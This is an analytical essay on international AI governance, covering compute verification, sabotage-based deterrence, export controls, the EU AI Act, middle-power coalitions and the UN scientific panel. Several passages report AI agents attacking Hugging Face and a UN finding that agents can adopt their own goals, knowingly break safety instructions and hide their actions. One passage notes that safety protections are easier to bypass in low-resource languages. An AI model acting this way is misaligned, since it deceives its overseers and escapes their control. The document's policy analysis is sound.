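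Satellites can pick out a large data centre by its size, heat and power lines. Ten thousand H100 chips draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Other industrial plants use that much electricity too, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it hasn't been converted into a data centre.

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish large-scale training, which the treaty bans, from running finished models for users, which it allows. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, so fitting slow cables would largely prevent training while still allowing models to run. The operator would also declare what jobs the chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check the results. Power meters would give an estimate of all the computing done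 in the building, which the declared jobs should explain. The figures need to match closely, because if a tenth of the work on 10,000 H100s went unexplained, it could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues draw on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They think any one layer could verify compliance if it worked fully.

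| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared jobs do not explain | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
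| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Nearly ready, but depends on staff being willing to talk |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Simple, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use already, but hard to prove to others |

The verification methods that are ready now depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to build on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret. They had seen little progress a year later, so they now count the two to five years from 2025. They think a weaker version might take only months.

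*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of a cluster's past activity without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method does not address the separate problem of finding undeclared clusters.

Costs are much less certain. As a rough guide, the IAEA spends around €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear verification, about the price of 5,000 H100s in 2025. It monitors over 700 facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI inspectorate would need rarer technical skills and probably more staff on site, but even several times this sum would be small compared with the cost of the data centres being inspected. The risk that inspectors see trade or military secrets may matter more than the expense.

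Some AI development would be hard to detect even with good equipment, because small clusters look like ordinary computers, a few researchers can develop an idea with little hardware, and armed forces will want to keep inspectors out of their data centres. Inspectors also cannot measure how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not another Soviet missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring radiation from their warheads, but no physical test can distinguish two AI models in this way.

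### An IAEA for AI

Many proposals for an AI inspectorate are modeled on the IAEA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out the parallels. A register of chips would correspond to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, monitoring power use to testing the environment for radioactive traces, and controls on chip-making to limits on enriching uranium. Physical inspection would be much the same in both.

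The IAEA mainly checks states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to do its hardest work in the two countries furthest ahead in AI. The better precedents for that work are the treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites without an agency in between.

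### Peace by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different design, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which each power deters the other from building superintelligence unilaterally by threatening to sabotage the project. They doubt that a moratorium would work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could be sure that the other had stopped.

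Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, so its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. The rivals could also disrupt the project, because frontier data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Their threats would rise in steps from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missiles, to give the other side chances to back down. The main "red line" is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no humans involved.

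MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that anyone could police that line. AI takes over research gradually, so there may never be a clear moment when a rival crosses it, and the last stretch might go too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have the step from automated research to superintelligence taking months or years. They add that deterrence often works without exact limits. For instance, American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be.

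MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and a developer can restart training from a saved copy. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that threatening to destroy a country's programme gives it little reason to stop voluntarily, because it would lose the programme either way.

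Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that gets it and the attempt costs 5. If a rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, trying is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5, so sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter the attempt. A lower success rate would deter a country that also feared losing control of its own system. If sabotage isn't reliable enough to deter the attempt, the rival has to threaten something besides the project, which brings the two countries closer to war.

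Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are useful even if they do not prevent the attempt. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, may choose less alarming methods, and may prefer inspections to a constant threat of sabotage. MIRI thinks the argument about inspections is circular, because the threat is supposed to lead to inspections, but a rival needs inspections to know when to carry it out. This objection is slightly overstated, since spying could give the rival a rough picture at first.

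The comparison with nuclear deterrence is less help than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets the two side by side. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking. Striking pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

For an attack with a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile, victory would have to be worth at least 19 times the damage from retaliation. In the race to build human-level AI, the paper argues, the loser has no way to retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too. Waiting is therefore unsafe, whereas a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can wait safely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works by pre-emption rather than retaliation. It therefore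 needs early warning and a reliable way to stop the other side, which are also the hardest things for a treaty to provide.

The two designs overlap. The MIRI draft allows sabotage as a last resort, and Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to develop into a system of verification. The designs differ mainly on when the threat should apply. MIRI would apply it when a country makes advanced chips or gathers them in large numbers, which others can see years before anyone automates research. That makes the threat more practical but compliance harder, because a country would have to give up much useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

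### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving the inspection of companies to national governments. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator was enforcing them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

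Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States checks whether foreign regulators meet them. In 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico's regulator, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. This kind of penalty is believable because it does very little harm to the country that imposes it and does not involve an attack.

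The penalty would be much weaker against the United States or China, because most countries would find it painful to do without American AI and Chinese goods. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into a military laboratory. And a regulator can appear adequate while knowing less than the companies it oversees. Certification therefore seems better suited to spreading a rule after both powers have accepted it than to making either accept one.

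### Agreements on a single danger

Washington and Beijing could also begin with something smaller, such as the ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council. The MIRI draft includes a possible staged route, beginning with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. The two governments would then tell each other in confidence about their most powerful systems and announce very large training runs in advance, with limits to follow later.

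Governments give up less under a narrow rule than under a broad one, but a narrow rule can be harder to check. Checking a ban on using AI for biological weapons would require knowing what people ask a model to do, because the same data centre could be used to design vaccines. If a rule banned AI-assisted attacks on power grids, a government would notice an attack but might struggle to prove who had carried it out or whether AI had helped. Such rules, like the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, may hold without much checking until a crisis changes what a government wants.

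Advance notice of training runs is relatively easy to verify because satellites can see the data centres that the largest runs need, and releasing a powerful model from an unannounced run would reveal the breach. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. Although notice would not slow anyone down, it would show each government where the other's large clusters were and how many chips they held. Both would need that information to police any later limit.

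## Can AI risk be governed without agreement between the major powers?

A treaty, mutual deterrence and even advance notice of training runs all depend on Washington and Beijing accepting the same rule. Claim B is that nobody can prevent the worst outcomes unless they do. It would be false if even one arrangement worked with the agreement of only one of them, or of neither. That arrangement would have to reduce the dangers that cross borders, chiefly mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and war between the powers, and keep working even if any country tried to evade it.

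### Holding back chips

The United States can stop selling chips to China without China's consent. American companies design the best AI chips, and foreign factories use enough American technology that the US government claims authority over their exports too. It has used this power since 2022, though not steadily.

| Date | Change in American export controls |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them |
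| October 2023 | Ban extended to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits |
| January 2025 | Biden adds limits for most other countries, and controls on the weights of some closed models |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the January rule |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a share of the revenue |
| November 2026 | New licences for supplying data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |

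Until the latest change to US export controls, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the new rule covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

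There is fairly good evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese AI. China has little of the world's AI compute, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. There is less evidence that the controls have kept Chinese AI far behind, since it has lagged by an average of only seven months over almost the whole period they have been in place. A follower can copy the leader's methods and needs less computing to repeat a result, so a large shortage of chips has not caused a long delay. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

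The controls may also be losing their effect. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese orders had been few because China was building its own. He thought its chip industry was "probably many years behind". *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who predicted that American pressure would speed up the switch to domestic chips. Global Times is state-run and has a strong motive to report that sanctions backfire, but Bessent's remark about the H200 orders is consistent with the prediction.

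Chip controls can delay a reckless project in China, which gives everyone more time to prepare for a loss of control over AI. They do not limit American laboratories, which are ahead and would probably develop the most dangerous capabilities first. They also do little against misuse, because anyone can download a Chinese open model and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. And they may slightly raise the risk of war, because if China cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose from a conflict that wrecks the factories there.

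### Rules that travel with a market

The European Union has little frontier AI of its own, but developers want its roughly 450 million people as customers. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there. The Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover from August 2026.

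Supporters hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because one product is cheaper than two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a disagreement about whether this will happen with AI. One side points out that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. With data protection, by contrast, companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. The other side argues that the measures in the Act's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would cost too much.

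Both could be right about different rules. Suppose a developer earns 20 in Europe and 80 elsewhere, and always picks the cheapest response to a new European rule. The costs in this example are invented.

| European rule | Comply everywhere | Comply only in Europe | Leave Europe | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More documents | 3 | 1 | 20 | Europe only |
| Safety changes to the model itself | 5 | 30 | 20 | Everywhere |
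| A cap on how capable a model may be | 60 | 10 | 20 | Europe gets an older model |

On these numbers, Europe can spread fairly cheap safety measures that change the model, but it cannot make foreign laboratories slow down. The Act is therefore more useful against misuse than against a race. Safeguards that stop a model from helping someone in Europe make a biological weapon would probably also work elsewhere.

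The Act also has gaps that matter for loss of control. It exempts military and national security systems and most research before a model goes on the market. It would largely not apply to a laboratory that kept its best model to itself and used it to speed up its own AI research, or to a Chinese developer with no European customers.

The Act is politically weaker than it looked in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks the Act has faltered and that its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, sixteen have AI rules that address at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions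 are binding, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### What middle powers can bargain with

Middle powers, influential states that do not lead in frontier AI, have begun to act together. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed a capability threshold.

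The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Press reports listed France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

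The Paris Call covers AI models during training and internal use, a stage the AI Act mostly misses. Developers promised to have ways of shutting down the models they control, even at that stage. Signatories also agreed to publish test results in a common format and to work on sharing warnings about serious incidents. But outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate", the signatories set no common limit on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, called the text weak. Each developer still decides when to shut down its own models, and breaking its commitments would damage only its reputation.

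To get more than promises, a coalition would need something that Washington or Beijing wanted. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers are exceedingly unlikely to develop their own frontier systems, because they lack enough capital, energy, chips and talent. One option in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that allies pool such chokepoints and trade them for access to frontier AI.

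Forethought has published a more ambitious plan, in which middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI was advancing very fast. They would then use that leverage to insist that any American or Chinese superintelligence refuse to help its owner disempower them. Checking compliance would require inspecting how the developer had trained the system, which is the hardest kind of inspection to obtain.

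The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have real leverage through the chip supply chain, but it is hard to use. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, so it cannot threaten to cut China off from them. The remaining leverage is mostly over the United States, which protects Japan and South Korea and is Taiwan's main source of arms. ASML also depends on light sources that it makes in San Diego. A cut-off would not affect chips already in data centres, so it would slow the next generation of models more than the current one.

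In 2026, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that it was lobbying against a bill in Washington. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the bill would let the United States block some of the Dutch company ASML's sales to China. Because the Dutch government has to lobby the United States to protect ASML's exports, it is in a poor position to withhold those exports from the United States.

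Middle powers could therefore probably win better access to American models, which is the goal of several of these plans. But to force a slowdown, they would have to make threats that most of them could not carry out without doing themselves too much harm. Each would also be tempted to make its own deal and leave the burden to the others, as in Barrett's theory of why large coalitions collapse.

### Each power regulating its own companies

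The United States and China could each restrain their own AI developers without an agreement. Both have selfish reasons to do so. If an American laboratory lost control of an AI, for example, Americans would probably be among the first to suffer. But a government that considers only harm to its own citizens will do too little to prevent global disasters. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so such a government there would ignore some 96% of the deaths in an evenly spread pandemic. Extinction is different, because the deaths of its own citizens would give a government that believed in the danger enough reason to act.

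American federal policy has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until the White House published them in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those dates.

| What each company has promised | By when |
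|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public schedule for building technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| If possible, a compliance review by a committee of independent directors | End of January 2027 |

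None of these dates had arrived by 6 December, so the accord could be judged only by its design. Stan points out that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may confirm that a company follows its own rules without finding out whether those rules are any good. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

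Binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and focuses on catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Because the leading developers do business in California, its legislature can affect the development of the most advanced models in a way that most national governments cannot.

China's rules are more binding but have a different focus. China has required security assessments since 2023 and labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law that mentions AI risk took effect in January 2026. The 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a company that trained a dangerous model for its own research.

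Either government can undo the other's restraint by declining to match it, and each can drop its own rules when it thinks the other is catching up. If both adopted similar limits, though, that would be great-power agreement in the broad sense. They already refrain from nuclear testing in much this way. Success by this route would refute only the narrower claim that the two governments have to negotiate, and the broad version of claim B could still be true.

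### Many bodies and no centre

If no single arrangement is enough, several together might be. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies and rules on one subject, with none in charge of the rest. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 article about plant genetic resources. AI now has a regime complex, made up of the UN bodies, WAICO, the Council of Europe's convention, the summits and the Paris Call.

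Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, defends the potential of such a system in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). As Chesterman explains in his review of the book, overlapping bodies can try different rules and learn from each other. Maas would aim the rules at what AI systems can do, and is sceptical of banning techniques because most have both good and bad uses. He also accepts that small, informal groups of like-minded states may have to settle a norm first, even if that fragments the system further. Chesterman finds this a "very glass-half full" view when respect for international law is so low.

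Maas had earlier weighed the alternative in a 2020 paper with Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They argued that a central body has more political weight, and that a poor country can more easily afford to attend one forum than ten. A central body also stops states from choosing the least demanding forum. But central bodies are slow to create and hard to change, and they must choose between demanding rules with few members and weak rules with many. The paper concluded that a well-designed central body could do better than a fragmented system, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. The difficulty of changing a central body looks more serious now than in 2020, because AI has quickly outgrown the definitions in existing rules.

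How much safety a regime complex adds depends on whether its members have different gaps. Suppose five bodies each miss half of all dangerous projects. Together they would miss about 3% (0.5⁵) if their gaps were unrelated, but still half if their gaps were identical. The gaps in AI governance overlap heavily. The European Act, the Council of Europe's convention and China's 2023 rules all largely leave out research before release, and none of the bodies has bound both leading powers to a limit. More such bodies would help with ordinary harms and incident reporting, but they would all miss a secret military project.

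### When a small agreement grows

An arrangement among only some countries may still be worth having if it makes a general one easier to reach later. During the Cold War, some small groups made rules that spread to other countries, while others kept the two sides apart.

From 1949 the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries. It may have slowed the Soviet army, but it could not grow into a general agreement because its purpose was to weaken the countries outside it. Russia joined a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and CoCom had closed. In contrast, the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western-aligned countries set up in 1987, aimed to stop missiles spreading to other states. Russia joined in 1995. China never became a member, but under pressure from American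 sanctions it promised in 1992 to follow the original guidelines. The United States soon accused it of breaking that promise. Russia and China could accept the missile rules more easily because the rules did not single them out and the spread of missiles threatened them too.

Smaller states can also do technical work that a later agreement would need. In 1976 a group of scientists, set up on Sweden's initiative, began working out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect nuclear tests. Twenty years later, the test-ban treaty adopted such a network. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests a similar role in AI, with middle powers as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. Its funders expect to spend around $10 million on the subject. This role seems a better use of middle powers' position than making threats. Neither superpower would want the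 other's inspectors in its data centres, but each might object slightly less to inspectors from Norway or Singapore.

Judging by these precedents, the Paris Call could grow. It is open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), and common testing methods would be useful to China too. American chip controls are much more like CoCom than the Paris Call is.

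Pax Silica may also force countries to choose between the United States and China. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could not also join China's AI framework. The countries had signed either Pax Silica or another American statement on AI. If Washington enforces that choice, it will lose states that could carry proposals between the two sides, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls "technological swing states". A country that had chosen one side would also find it harder to convince the other that its inspectors were neutral.

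### Could governments control the companies anyway?

Even full agreement between the United States and China might not be enough to govern AI risk if governments no longer hold the relevant power. Chesterman argues that states' authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". A small number of firms control computing, cloud services and model development, and much of the economy now depends on their success. He points to a contrast in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

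The same essay contains much of the reply. Chesterman cites the chip controls as proof that states still have power. Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell its best permitted chips to China. Governments can also bar a model from their market, refuse permission to build a data centre, or require a licence for training, and no AI company has an army or a court system with which to resist them.

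Governments more often lack the will to control AI than the power to do so. The January 2025 controls on model weights ended because a new administration did not want them. When the Trump administration did provide for government checks on frontier models before release, it made them voluntary and kept the benchmarks secret. Lobbying influences what governments want, and a president whose economy relies on AI investment will hesitate to disrupt that investment. Chesterman's worry is strongest here, because a company may not need to defy a government that is afraid to give it orders.

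Companies also know things that governments do not. After the break-in at Hugging Face, officials would have needed OpenAI's records to explain what its agents had been doing. Two governments could agree to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human approval, but neither would know whether the laboratories in its own country were complying.

A few companies can sometimes use their power to support safety before states act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted the Paris Call although their own government did not. But Google, Meta and every Chinese developer stayed out, and a company that keeps a costly promise while its rivals ignore it will lose customers to them.

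A licence to train frontier models would address both the reluctance to give orders and the lack of knowledge, since a company would have to disclose its plans and tests before it could start. The United States or China could introduce one without the other's consent. China already has part of a licensing system, because it requires registration of AI services offered to the public. The closest equivalent in the United States is the auditor that each of the six companies has promised to hire by 31 December.

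## Who should decide: experts or the public?

Whoever licenses the training of frontier models has to decide how safe a model must be. Few people understand the models well enough to judge this, but a wrong decision would affect everyone.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl saw the same difficulty with nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that democracies had in practice left their most important decision to a few specialists, and he called this guardianship, after the trained rulers in Plato's *Republic*. The specialists knew far more about missiles than other citizens did, but Dahl denied that they knew more about which risks were worth taking.

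### Facts, limits and penalties

Governing a dangerous technology requires finding the facts, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and enforcing that decision. Different people can do each of these jobs. In Iran's case, states had set the limits on its nuclear programme by treaty, IAEA inspectors reported in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006.

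Acceptable risk is the hardest of these to leave to experts. Britain's safety regulator has long treated a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public. The Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade works out to about 1% a year, a hundred times that limit. Other experts can dispute the estimate, but their expertise cannot settle whether a limit for industrial sites is right for AI. A patient whose disease AI might cure could reasonably accept more risk than a healthy parent of young children, even if both had the science right.

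Experts have a much better claim to establish the facts. Few legislators could design a test for whether a model is hiding what it can do. Experts can also react to a new model faster than a parliament, and rival governments are more likely to accept the same rule if they start from the same evidence. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls technical consensus necessary for any global commitment on AI harms. That is too strong, since governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before scientists proved what caused the hole.

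Expert authority has limits even on factual questions. In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late to act by the time it exists. If experts cannot say how likely a disaster is, they can only draw on their own caution or optimism when advising a government whether to wait.

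AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, told reporters in July 2026 that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else sees what the developers choose to share, according to a UN transcript. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could investigate the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them access. Governments also depend on the companies for information, and three of the four outsiders who briefed the Security Council in September ran AI companies.

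A narrow group of experts can also overlook problems. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", according to the Panel's report. A later brief by the Panel found that safety protections are sometimes easier to get round in languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Engineers who tested a model only in English would miss both problems. Wider membership can therefore make a group's findings more accurate, whether or not it is also fairer.

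### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The secretary-general considered applicants' expertise, discipline and region, as well as nominations from governments. He recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with no more than two people of any nationality. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, and Russia has one.

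The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported. The American delegate called the Panel and the UN's new dialogue on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN account of the meeting. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

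The American objection did not stop the Panel, but it made it less likely that the Trump administration would act on the findings.

The Panel cannot set rules or recommend policies. The resolution that created it also excludes military AI, so the Panel cannot assess how AI might affect decisions to use nuclear weapons or start a major attack. Yet human involvement in such decisions is almost the only rule that the United States and China appear to have accepted. The Panel mainly reviews existing research, so its work has the same gaps as what companies have published.

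The UN's AI panel is also not fully independent. Members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose conflicts of interest, but four of the 40 work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, have supported the panel's work with money and services.

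The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they do not. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also said that the extent of the risk from AI-assisted biological weapons remains poorly understood. A full report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

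The members had to agree broadly on the text, though not on every point. Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". The report's warnings are more credible because people who disagree about much else accepted them. But such a report may understate a danger that only half the members believe in, and that danger could be the most important one.

Critics doubt that the Panel can be as neutral as it aims to be. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to its definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". A 2019 definition by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the Panel's mentions neither people nor objectives. Salvaggio argues that this hides the responsibility of the companies that build the systems. The wording matters because governments often copy definitions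 into law. However, Salvaggio acknowledges that the same Panel report blames harm mainly on decisions about how to design and deploy AI.

### How close should governments be to the science?

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) mentions that both supporters and critics have called the Panel an "IPCC for AI". The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has assessed climate science for the UN since 1988. But the UN designed its AI panel quite differently, and in some ways it is more like the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023.

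| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it says? | Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line | The chair and writers | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| What can governments do? | Block a sentence in a summary | Nominate experts, who comment on drafts | Approve the members, but not the findings |
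| How long does a report take? | Six or seven years for a full cycle | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

Governments that have approved every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it as someone else's opinion. They also learn much about the science while debating the text. But they can remove findings that embarrass them. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions growth in richer and poorer groups of countries from a summary, though the charts stayed in the full report.

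Approving a scientific summary does not oblige a government to act on it, either. In October 2018 governments approved the climate panel's summary on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would not let a UN conference "welcome" the report.

The long cycle would be a worse problem for AI. If governments had begun a seven-year assessment when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would not finish it until late 2029.

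The International AI Safety Report's writers have full control of its content, and its advisory panel can only give technical feedback. This makes the report quick to produce and hard for a government to censor, but it also means that no government has to defend it. China is among the countries listed in the 2026 edition, but the United States, which backed the first edition, is not. Nearly all of the writers work in Europe or North America, and Britain's AI Security Institute runs much of the secretariat (Bengio et al.).

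The UN panel tries to combine global membership with speed. It published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, about two months after the attack and two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as a sign of safety.

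If governments had needed to approve that brief line by line, the United States could have delayed or weakened it. But such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

The Panel and the International AI Safety Report are less independent of each other than they seem. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two members of the Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report for its account of the evidence dilemma. When the two agree, a sceptical government could fairly object that the agreement comes partly from the same people.

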